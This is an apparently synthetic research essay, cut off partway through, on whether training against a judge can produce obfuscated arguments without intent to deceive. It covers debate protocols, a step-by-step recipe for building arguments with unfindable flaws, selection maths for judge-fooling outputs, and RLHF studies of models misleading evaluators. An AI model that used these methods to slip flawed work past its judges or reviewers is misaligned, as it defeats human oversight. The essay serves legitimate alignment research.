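# Whether obfuscated arguments can emerge from training pressure without intent to deceive

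## What an obfuscated argument is, and what intent would add

An obfuscated argument supports a wrong conclusion and has a flaw that is very hard to find. Nearly all of its steps are true, and the argument is too large for anyone to find the few false ones by checking each step. The term comes from research on debate, a proposed method of training AI systems in which two AI debaters argue before a judge, whose verdict sets their reward. The term dates to 2020, when *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported on experiments at OpenAI in which people played the debaters.

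The people who built those arguments knew they were defending a wrong answer and were trying to win. A model in training may have no such intent. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more frequent regardless of why it was rewarded, and a judge who overlooks a flaw rewards the flawed argument as if it were sound. So it is an open question whether training against a judge could produce obfuscated arguments in a model that does not aim to deceive and has no representation of the judge's blind spots.

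The answer matters because many safeguards against misleading AI output target dishonesty, either by training a model to report what it believes or by searching its internal activity for signs that it is asserting something it represents as false. If a bad argument can arise without a lie, these safeguards may not prevent or detect it.

The problem also matters in practice for AI developers. Training works best when a program can check the answer, but for many tasks no program can. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science study. Its reviewer would have to notice, among many other things, that the agent had computed hundreds of statistics on subgroups and then written up the most surprising one. Even on mathematics problems, training on a judge's verdicts can go wrong. *Debate Training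 Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from August 2026, describes a model that learned directly from another language model's verdicts. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell.

### Debate and reinforcement learning from a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, who is human in the original proposal, reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters choose their own answers, so both can defend the same one.

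Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears a single line of argument rather than every consideration for every destination. That line of argument is still some evidence, because each debater had every reason to attack the other's answer at its weakest point. This reasoning depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

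A proof supports this hope in an idealised setting. If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than the class of problems such a judge could settle alone. But the proof needs the unlimited computing power because an honest debater must always be able to find the false step, however deep it lies, and real debaters may not be able to.

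Verdicts serve as rewards, much as in other reinforcement learning. The model writes an argument, the judge gives a verdict, and a parameter update makes arguments like the winning ones more likely and arguments like the losing ones less likely. Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers can train a second model to imitate their verdicts, update it as the debates change, and use it to supply the rewards, an approach Barnes explained in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. A developer can also train one model directly on the verdict, without an opponent.

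A verdict covers the whole exchange and doesn't show why the judge found one side convincing. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of their work on debate in late 2019, gives two examples of where this can lead. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers. And in an earlier OpenAI experiment, an agent acting in a three-dimensional simulator learned a wrong behaviour that looked right in the two-dimensional clips its human evaluator watched. Few people would say the agent had any idea what its evaluator could see. However, its error was crude enough that a second camera might well have exposed it, whereas an obfuscated argument survives a close look.

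Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this worry. They were reassured that debaters could choose their sides freely, so none was rewarded specifically for fooling the human. But they conceded that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive, and added that ordinary reinforcement learning agents already learn to fool their reward functions without any debate.

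### The debates between people

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues took the questions for their experiments from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One of them asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One debater argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges who were attentive but bad at physics, so each judge had to get five out of five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Their goal was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

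At first the dishonest debaters relied on ordinary tricks, such as dodging questions or using "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one place and only the ice in another. The researchers changed the rules to stop this, but one tactic still worked after all the changes. Under the new rules, each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim. A debater could also question a stand-in who answered for the opponent without having seen the later part of the debate, so that if the opponent changed their story, the answers would contradict each other.

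Barnes and Christiano describe arguments that are invalid because of a few false steps, but so large that a straightforward search is unlikely to find any of them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the false steps are. The honest debater can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

An honest debater may be able to say only that an obfuscated argument contains a mistake they can't locate, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other doubts. Checking single steps barely helps, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is true, as are all the steps in the sound one. If the honest debater can convince the judge that the opponent would have found any mistake in the sound argument, the opponent's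 failure to produce one counts as evidence that the argument is sound. The tactic works only when the honest debater can't do this.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the structure with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors. Tests exist that show a number to be composite without finding its factors, so the honest debater runs one and supplies a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues as follows:

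1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

Therefore it has none. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the two steps seem about equally likely to be true to both debaters. The honest debater knows that at least one step is false but cannot reliably tell which, because doing so would amount to factoring the number. If both steps are applied only to the smaller of the two primes, someone who could always tell which side of X that prime lies on could halve the range, choose a new X and repeat, and would have the factor after about a thousand halvings.

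The dishonest debater can then defend each of the two steps by splitting its range in half, and keep halving the new ranges for nineteen rounds in all. This produces just over a million narrow claims about the smaller prime, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks a hundred claims at random has about one chance in ten thousand of finding the false one.

Barnes and Christiano do not expect this example to defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a proof about primality testing would be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The physics questions worry them more, because the honest arguments are also long and fragile. They laid out two of these honest arguments as trees of claims, and each had reached about thirty claims with less than half of the tree written down. To side with the honest debater, the judge often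 had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim.

### A recipe that runs on ignorance

Their general method for constructing such arguments goes roughly like this:

1. Take the answer you have to defend, which may or may not be true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that it has enough substance to support your answer, should it be false and the judge let you assume it.
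4. Make sure that an honest debater might plausibly have said it.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that your answer follows from it, then defend those claims in the same way.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many false claims that nobody has successfully challenged. With enough of these claims, the debater can easily support a false conclusion.

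A version in formal logic shows why the flaw gets harder to find with every round. Let F be the false conclusion, and let A be a statement that is equally likely to be true or false. The debater asserts A and that A implies F. Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, either A itself or, if A is true, the implication. The debater then introduces two more such statements, B and C, and replaces each assertion with a pair of claims. To defend A, the debater claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. The debater defends the other assertion the same way, using C. Exactly one of the four new claims is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

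| If the facts are | the only false claim is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each row has a probability of one in four if the three statements are independent. After k rounds there are 2^k claims, and each has a 1 in 2^k chance of being the false one.

A debater can follow the recipe without knowing where the flaw lies, or even that its answer is wrong, since the starting answer "may or may not be true". It picks claims that neither it nor an opponent of equal ability can settle. To do this, it needs some sense of its own uncertainty and, for the fourth step, of how an honest debater would sound. The people in the experiments supplied both deliberately. Whether training could produce the same kind of argument without anyone following a recipe is a separate question.

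The evidence that the tactic works is thin, by Barnes's own account. She told Filan that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them, and that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that it can be done. A reader of the 2020 report asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. Experts may have hunches about an argument, but these are hard to justify to a judge who doesn't share their experience. Barnes said that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because energy arguments are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

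### Obfuscated arguments and flaws that judges miss

Later definitions keep the same core but differ slightly in what they cover. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, although finding the flaw is computationally infeasible for either. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an argument with one false subclaim among many, where the opponent can do no better than guess which one it is. Li and colleagues describe a dishonest argument that one debater can produce efficiently and the other cannot efficiently refute. Unlike the other two, their definition covers cases where the debater making the argument knows where the flaw is. For example, someone who made a huge number by multiplying two primes could argue that it has no factors, knowing exactly which step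 is false, and the opponent still couldn't find that step.

In the strict sense, an argument is obfuscated only if neither debater can locate its flaw with reasonable effort. Training experiments often measure a broader category, hard-to-find flaws, which are errors the judge usually misses, whether or not an opponent could point them out. For example, a hurried judge may miss a bug that a second programmer would spot in a minute. Such a bug is a hard-to-find flaw, but it doesn't make the argument obfuscated. The distinction matters when interpreting results because debate can, at least in principle, handle the bug by having the opponent point it out, but it has no ready way to handle an argument whose flaw the opponent can't find either. Researchers have therefore designed new protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), where one player breaks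 a claim into subclaims and the other only assigns them probabilities.

An experiment with one model and one judge can therefore demonstrate hard-to-find flaws, but it cannot establish obfuscation in the strict sense on its own. That would require showing that a capable opponent also fails to find the error.

### Knowledge, a model of the judge, and intent

A debater that misleads a judge may know that its conclusion is false, and it may know where the flaw is. It may have a model of the judge, meaning a representation of the judge's weaknesses that it can use flexibly, for instance by arguing differently before a different judge. And it may intend to deceive, meaning that it produces the argument because the argument will cause the judge to believe something the debater thinks is false. People tend not to distinguish these four properties when they talk about "misleading arguments", but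 it is easy to have some of them without the others. A good teacher has a detailed model of her listeners and no wish to mislead them. Someone who lies to a stranger intends to deceive but may have little idea of what the stranger will believe. A mathematician can have none of the four and still publish a mistaken proof that colleagues accept for years, and Barnes and Christiano note that this has happened.

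| | Knows the conclusion is false | Knows where the flaw is | Has a model of the judge | Intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater who plants an error | yes | yes | usually | yes |
| Dishonest debater in the physics debates | yes | no | yes | yes, as part of the role |
| Mathematician with a mistaken proof | no | no | no | no |
| Model that only repeats what earned reward (hypothetical) | perhaps | no | no | no |

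The dishonest human debaters knew that their answer was wrong, because the experimenters had chosen it for that reason. They also had some idea of what would confuse a layperson about ice cubes. They were trying to win, which meant getting the judge to accept the wrong answer, but they didn't know where the flaw in their argument was. So the experiments make a fair case, subject to Barnes's caveats, that a debater can mislead without knowing where its own argument breaks. They provide no evidence on whether intent is necessary, since every dishonest debater had it. They also didn't involve training a model. A reply under the 2020 report raises the possibility that models could be good at a tactic that does not come naturally to people, but this is a conjecture about ability and leaves open whether training would lead models to use the tactic.

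Many researchers avoid the word "intend" because it is contentious whether a machine can intend anything. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a definition that an experimenter can test. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent, were that action also certain to produce the outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the money had been coming anyway, he would have left the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. He would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect that he foresaw but did not intend.

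In symbols, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another, π′. It intends an outcome if that outcome belongs to some set of outcomes Y for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held as it would be under π],

where U is the agent's utility and E its expected value, and if no smaller set would do. The minimality condition keeps side effects out. The full definition also restricts the comparison to the circumstances in which the agent meant to bring the outcome about, so that a lucky accident does not count.

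Ward and colleagues' test can be applied to debate, although they did not study it. An experimenter would guarantee that the judge believes a claim the debater takes to be false, for example by using a judge who has already accepted the claim and will not reconsider. The experimenter would make sure the debater knows this, then compare what it writes with what it writes when the belief is not guaranteed. If the debater drops a tortuous argument for something plainer, that is evidence that it had been using the argument to produce the belief. If it keeps the tortuous argument, producing the belief was probably not its reason for using it, or not its only reason. The experimenter needs separate evidence that the debater takes the claim to be false, because an honest advocate also argues in order to convince.

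The definition counts the necessary steps towards a goal as intended along with the goal, so a robot that intends to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans. Likewise, a debater whose goal is reward would intend to convince the judge. But a trained system need not pursue what earned it reward in training. In CoinRun, a video game, the player has to collect a coin, which by default sits at the far right of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of an agent trained on this version, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level. A second agent, trained with coins in many positions, did change its course. By the test of Ward and colleagues, only the second agent intended to get the coin. A debater could be like the first agent, with habits shaped by past verdicts but no aim of winning them.

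To test a language model's intent, Ward and colleagues tell it in the prompt that the outcome is already guaranteed and see whether its behaviour changes. GPT-4 told a user who feared a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin to seek emergency help. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which they read as evidence that it had intended to get the user to medical help. The method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. If the added words only led GPT-4 to recognise what the text was about, it had no such intention. It may have had one if they instead shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Telling a debater that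 the judge already agrees could likewise change more than the debater's belief about the outcome. Behaviour is a reliable guide to an agent's reasons only if the agent adapts near-optimally to changes in its circumstances, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well language models do so.

The word "unintended" is also ambiguous, because it often describes the developers' intent and not the model's. Both uses occur in the original proposal for debate. Irving and colleagues describe the designers' aims when they write that they are "not explicitly training agents for deception", but they describe the debaters' intent when they hope that imperfect debaters will sometimes miss arguments without intentionally misleading the human. Wen and colleagues, who trained language models on feedback from evaluators and tested the results on people, use "unintended sophistry" for convincing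 but wrong output that the developers did not mean to train. The term does not specify whether the model intends to deceive. A model could acquire an intent to deceive that no developer wanted, and a developer could reward misleading arguments on purpose and end up with a model that produces them out of habit, much as the CoinRun agent ran to the right.

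## The theoretical argument: how selection alone could produce hard-to-find flaws

A model that only repeats what earned it reward has no wish to mislead anyone. The argument that it could come to mislead its judge anyway has four premises:

1. The reward for an argument depends on the judge's verdict.
2. The judge misses some flaws more often than others.
3. The starting model sometimes produces the commonly missed flaws by chance.
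4. Training makes rewarded arguments more frequent.

If all four hold, the flaws that the judge tends to miss will make up a growing share of the model's mistakes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI agents that do safety research. They expect training on human approval to concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents are not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent that isn't scheming in this sense could still occasionally mislead a reviewer on purpose, but their argument doesn't require any intent to deceive.

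They make the argument in words, and the mathematics behind it is short. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from the starting model, π0, so that training doesn't wreck abilities it already has. For a question x, the best policy π is then the one that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0),

where y is the model's argument, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) over the arguments that the new policy produces. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one argument to another brings no gain. This happens when r(x,y) − β·ln(π(y|x)/π0(y|x)) has the same value for every argument, which gives

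π*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula has no term for what the model believes, what it is trying to do, or whether its argument is true. Truth matters only as far as the judge can detect it. If the starting model produces two wrong arguments equally often and the judge gives one a higher reward, the optimal policy produces that one more often, by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β).

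### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 30% of the starting model's arguments are correct, 56% have an obvious flaw and 14% have a hidden one. The judge accepts 90% of the correct arguments, 10% of those with obvious flaws and 60% of those with hidden flaws. In each round of training, the developers sample many arguments, discard the ones the judge rejects, and train the model to produce the rest in the proportions that remain. This multiplies each share by its acceptance rate and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

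| | Judge accepts | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 30% | 66% | 81% |
| Obvious flaw | 10% | 56% | 14% | 2% |
| Hidden flaw | 60% | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| Hidden flaws as a share of wrong arguments | | 20% | 60% | 90% |

(One round matches the formula if the reward is the natural logarithm of the acceptance rate and β is 1. Two rounds match it with β at ½.)

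Training has raised accuracy from 30% to 81%, and someone who relies on the arguments that the judge accepts is now misled 12% of the time, down from 34%. But the judge now rejects only 45% of the wrong arguments, down from 80%. This is because the remaining mistakes are mostly of the kind this judge misses, not because the judge has become worse.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* counts a model as hacking its judge when the judge's verdicts become less correlated with the truth. It measures this correlation with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. In the example, the coefficient falls from 0.65 to 0.37, so the model counts as hacking its judge even though the model's accuracy has nearly tripled.

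With more rounds, correct arguments would replace all the others, because the judge accepts them most often. After ten rounds, arguments with hidden flaws would make up less than 1% of the total. This depends on two conditions, and either can fail.

The first is that the model produces some correct arguments to begin with. On a question that is too hard for it, it may produce none. If we remove the correct arguments from the example, 80% of the remaining arguments have obvious flaws and 20% have hidden ones. After two rounds, 10% have obvious flaws and 90% have hidden ones. Accuracy is zero throughout, yet the judge's acceptance rate rises from 20% to 55%. A developer who watched only the reward would think the model was improving.

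The other condition is that the judge prefers correct arguments to the best wrong ones. A correct argument can be long and unfamiliar, and a wrong one can be neat. Suppose the judge accepts only 60% of the correct arguments and 90% of those with hidden flaws, with the same starting shares as before:

| Rounds | Correct | Obvious flaw | Hidden flaw | Judge accepts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 56% | 14% | 36% |
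| 1 | 50% | 15% | 35% | 63% |
| 2 | 48% | 2% | 50% | 74% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.3% | 61% | 78% |
| 5 | 22% | under 0.1% | 78% | 83% |

Accuracy rises at first, as training removes arguments with obvious flaws, then falls as arguments with hidden flaws replace correct ones. The acceptance rate rises throughout. Models trained directly on a judge's verdicts have shown the same pattern. In this simple scheme, accuracy can fall only if the judge accepts wrong arguments more often, on average, than correct ones. Real training is more complicated because what a model learns on one question also changes its answers to others.

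The example also shows that the argument doesn't rule out intent. Suppose half of the starting model's hidden flaws are honest mistakes and half are deliberate deceptions, and the judge accepts 50% of the mistakes and 70% of the deceptions. After two rounds, about two thirds of the hidden flaws would be deceptions. So hidden flaws can spread without intent, but training would favour deliberate deception if it worked better on the judge.

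### Whether judges' errors follow a pattern

Any training of this kind bases the reward on the judge's verdict, but that verdict may not cover the whole argument. In the experiments reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the judge had to decide only whether the model's final answer was correct, so a bad proof of the right answer could earn the full reward.

The researchers asked their judge for eight separate verdicts on each argument and used the average as the reward. Averaging reduces random errors but not errors the judge makes every time, and the selection argument depends on these consistent errors. If the judge in the worked example had accepted 20% of all wrong arguments, whatever their flaw, hidden flaws would have stayed at 20% of the wrong arguments. A post on debate theory, *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, makes the same distinction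 for human judges. A protocol can overcome noise in a person's answers by asking enough questions, but it also has to withstand the person's systematic errors.

The evidence that AI judges' errors follow a pattern is fairly strong. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from five of the top judges reached 89.61%. If three judges of that quality erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 97% of the time. The judges gained almost nothing from voting because they made most of their mistakes on the same items.

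AI judges' errors also tend towards leniency. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), at least 70% of the judge's errors were endorsements of wrong answers in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats. Errors were more evenly split in one pairing with a weak judge. These figures compare how often judges accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones, so they don't show which flaws the judges overlooked.

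Some expected biases may be small. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman et al., 2026) found that a preference for longer answers shifted AI judges' scores by less than 0.011 when the judges compared pairs of answers under a single rubric. But in *Debate Training*, when critiques had no length limit, the trained critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, which the researchers attributed to the judge's preference for length. These findings don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks differed. A bias too small to matter in ordinary text may also become large in text that training has pushed to exploit it, in which case testing a judge on ordinary text would understate the problem.

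Two papers from October 2026 test human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used short detective stories with a known culprit. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and neither was allowed to invent facts. The researchers then had one side's arguments and rebuttals rewritten in one of four ways: to lean on information the judge had met early on (anchoring), include logical fallacies, use professional-sounding jargon, or be longer. This produced 64 rewritten debates, of which half favoured the culprit's accuser and half favoured the other side. The study also used the four original debates. The analysis covered 369 participants, who each judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

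The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002). The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Selection can compound an effect of this size. If a judge accepts 50% of unembellished wrong arguments and 58.6% of embellished ones, ten rounds of selection make the embellished ones about five times as common relative to the unembellished ones. But both sides could use the tactics, so selection would spread them through true and false arguments alike. Of the tactics, fallacies are the most like hidden flaws, and their estimated effect was the smallest and could easily be zero. The 8.6 points may also overstate the tactics' usual effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least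 one of six AI judges. They told the models which tactics to use, and they note that they did not study whether training would lead models to discover them.

Only 30% of the participants could say which side had used a tactic. These participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. If noticing a tactic weakens it, training would favour versions that people don't notice. However, the people who noticed may simply have been more careful readers.

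Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the accuser spoke second. However, each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the gap may come from differences between the stories.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism about people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, one true and one false, for three turns each. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Across all the experiments, the researchers collected 507 human decisions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate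 to 57.6% after it (p = .028). When a single AI adviser argued for one statement, accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Even after a debate, judges were wrong about 42% of the time. Rewarding a model only for verdicts the judge is sure of would help somewhat, but judges who reported at least 85% confidence were still wrong a quarter of the time.

The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. The researchers also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Its accuracy went from 91% before the debate to 93% after with the true belief, and from 13% to 8% with the false one. It may have been partly following the instruction instead of weighing the arguments, but its errors were easy to predict from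 the belief it was given. A wrong argument that fits a judge's existing beliefs is more likely to be rewarded than one that contradicts them, so training would favor the ones that fit.

Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their statements, so, as they acknowledge, their experiment measures how judges do on average, and the worst case could be quite different. A model that chose its own claims could drift during training towards the ones its judge gets wrong.

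### Rare flaws and crude tricks

Reward can't strengthen an argument that the model never produces. In the formula, an argument with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability under π*. In practice, a strategy that occurs once in a billion attempts has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in a million training samples. This is a serious objection to the idea that selection alone could produce the most elaborate obfuscated arguments. The people in the debate experiments built theirs by choosing one evenly balanced subclaim after another, and a model is unlikely to do that by accident.

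Simpler hidden flaws arise much more easily. If each step of an argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, an argument of 100 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Nearly all of its steps will still be true, and nobody needs to have planned the errors. Bowkis and colleagues point out that current models already produce compelling but false mathematical proofs. They also expect AI agents to make mistakes that people wouldn't, which reviewers may not think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file scheming_test.py, which alerts the model under test that it is being tested for scheming.

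Training could also reach a complex strategy in small steps, if each step increases the reward. If adding a claim that nobody can settle makes a wrong argument slightly more convincing, training will reinforce it, and the next such claim can build on it. This path doesn't exist if a partly obfuscated argument convinces the judge less often than a plain mistake does. Researchers could check this by sampling the starting model many times, counting each kind of flaw, and measuring how often the judge accepts partly obfuscated arguments.

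Even if subtle flaws turn up, the model may find crude tricks first. In the *Debate Training* experiments, for instance, the critic resorted to bold type and capital letters, according to the researchers' post. In another invented case, suppose a crude trick appears in 10% of a model's arguments and fools the judge 80% of the time, while a subtle one appears in 0.1% and works 90% of the time. The subtle trick needs about forty rounds to become as common as the crude one, and the developers may well stop training before then. But they may also notice the crude trick and correct the judge. If the crude trick then works only 10% of the time, the subtle one becomes more common in the third round. Correcting the errors that are easy to see can therefore make subtle flaws spread faster.

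### What an opponent would change

The argument so far assumes that the model faces the judge alone. An opponent who points out a hidden flaw can make it obvious, so that the judge accepts arguments with that flaw less often and selection no longer favors them over arguments with obvious flaws. Some evidence for this comes from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which found that debate helped mainly by getting judges to stop accepting wrong answers, and that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

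However, the judge has to use what the opponent says. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examines 24 debates in which its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge failed to use it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by contrast, most wrong verdicts in debates came from a poor performance by the debater with the right answer, usually a bad choice of quotations. A better opponent could fix that problem, but not a judge's failure to use a correct argument.

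Even a very good opponent misses some flaws. In the worked example, 14% of arguments have hidden flaws. Suppose the opponent can expose the flaws in all of these except a remainder equal to 1% of all arguments. The judge now accepts 10% of the exposed arguments but still accepts 60% of the remainder. The remainder grows from 1.4% of the wrong arguments at the start to 34% after two rounds and 76% after three, although it is still only about 1% of all arguments. The opponent has made the model much more accurate, but selection now favours flaws that both the judge and the opponent miss, which could amount to obfuscated arguments in the strict sense.

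### Swapping the judge

A sceptic might say that the model in this story does represent the judge's blind spots after all. Training has fitted its policy to the judge's errors, so anyone who studied the policy closely could work out what those errors are. In that sense, the policy contains information about the judge. But a moth's wings also contain information about the eyesight of the birds that hunt it, and the moth knows nothing about birds. What matters here is whether the model can use the information flexibly, and an experimenter can find out by changing the judge:

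1. Train a debater against one judge, and record which flaws that judge misses.
2. Choose a second judge who misses different flaws. One might be a sucker for jargon, for example, and the other for length.
3. Tell the debater about the second judge, or show it some of that judge's past verdicts, but don't train it any further.
4. Compare the arguments it writes for the two judges.

If the debater faces a new judge and keeps using the jargon that worked on the first one, it has probably learned a habit. If it drops the jargon and writes at length, it is using a model of the judge. The test resembles moving the coin in CoinRun, but it changes the judge instead of the coin's position.

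The experimenter has to look at how the arguments change, because the debater's success rate could be misleading. The top judges in *SLMJury* shared most of their mistakes, so a debater with fixed habits could fool a new judge without adapting. Failure to adapt is also ambiguous, because the debater may not have understood the description of the new judge. Even a debater that adapts may not intend to deceive anyone.

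### Whether obfuscation is an attractor

If the selection argument is right, mistakes will shift towards flaws that judges miss. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* goes further and calls obfuscation "a likely attractor state in some settings", meaning one that debates tend to reach from many starting points. As evidence, it says that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work", referring to the debates between people that Barnes and Christiano described.

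These debates offer some support. Nobody asked the participants to write obfuscated arguments, and the tactic outlasted several changes to the rules. But people who want to win can plan a tactic, whereas training without intent can reinforce one only after the model happens to produce it. The debates are therefore better evidence about which tactics win than about which ones training would produce.

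Training may also reward obfuscation because it can help a debater who would otherwise lose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, suggests that a losing player might complicate the game on purpose to make its outcome more random. If confusion turns the verdict into a coin toss, a debater with a wrong answer who would win only 10% of plain debates wins 50% instead, while a debater who would win 90% drops to 50%. Confusing the judge therefore mainly helps the side that is wrong, and selection could produce this behaviour without any intent to confuse. This would explain a general drift towards complicated arguments, but it would not show that opponents can't find the flaws in them. To show that, researchers would need several training runs, with different starting models and rules, that all ended in wrong arguments whose flaws a capable opponent could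 not find.

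## Training one model against a judge: the human-evaluation study and its re-analysis

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with human evaluators whether training a model on a judge's approval makes its mistakes harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train language models, in which a second model (the reward model) imitates people's ratings and supplies the reward. The researchers trained two small language models with this kind of process, without telling either to mislead anyone. People accepted the models' wrong answers much more often after the training. A later re-analysis found problems in the training code that cast doubt on part of this result.

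### How the experiment worked

An automatic substitute for a human judge provided the reward during training, and the people who judged the models took no part in it. The models could therefore mislead people only if what they had learned from the substitute also worked on people.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. For each question, the model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and write an argument for its choice. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 separately against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on 8,525 human verdicts on earlier arguments about questions of this kind. The general one was trained on 38,716 choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare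 two models' replies and pick the better one.

In the other task, DeepSeek-Coder, also with 7 billion parameters, wrote Python programs to solve problems from APPS, a hard benchmark with an average of 34 tests per problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes all of its tests. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers watched how people check programs and based the reward on that. People wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept them simple, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem and 0 if it didn't. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with human verdicts.

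The researchers then hired and trained evaluators, and dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless. This left 35 freelancers to judge the answers and ten computer science or electronic engineering students to judge the programs. The freelancers could see the passage but had only three minutes to decide, too little time to read most passages in full. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For each task, they judged the model's outputs from before and after training on 250 questions, without knowing which version had produced them.

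| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
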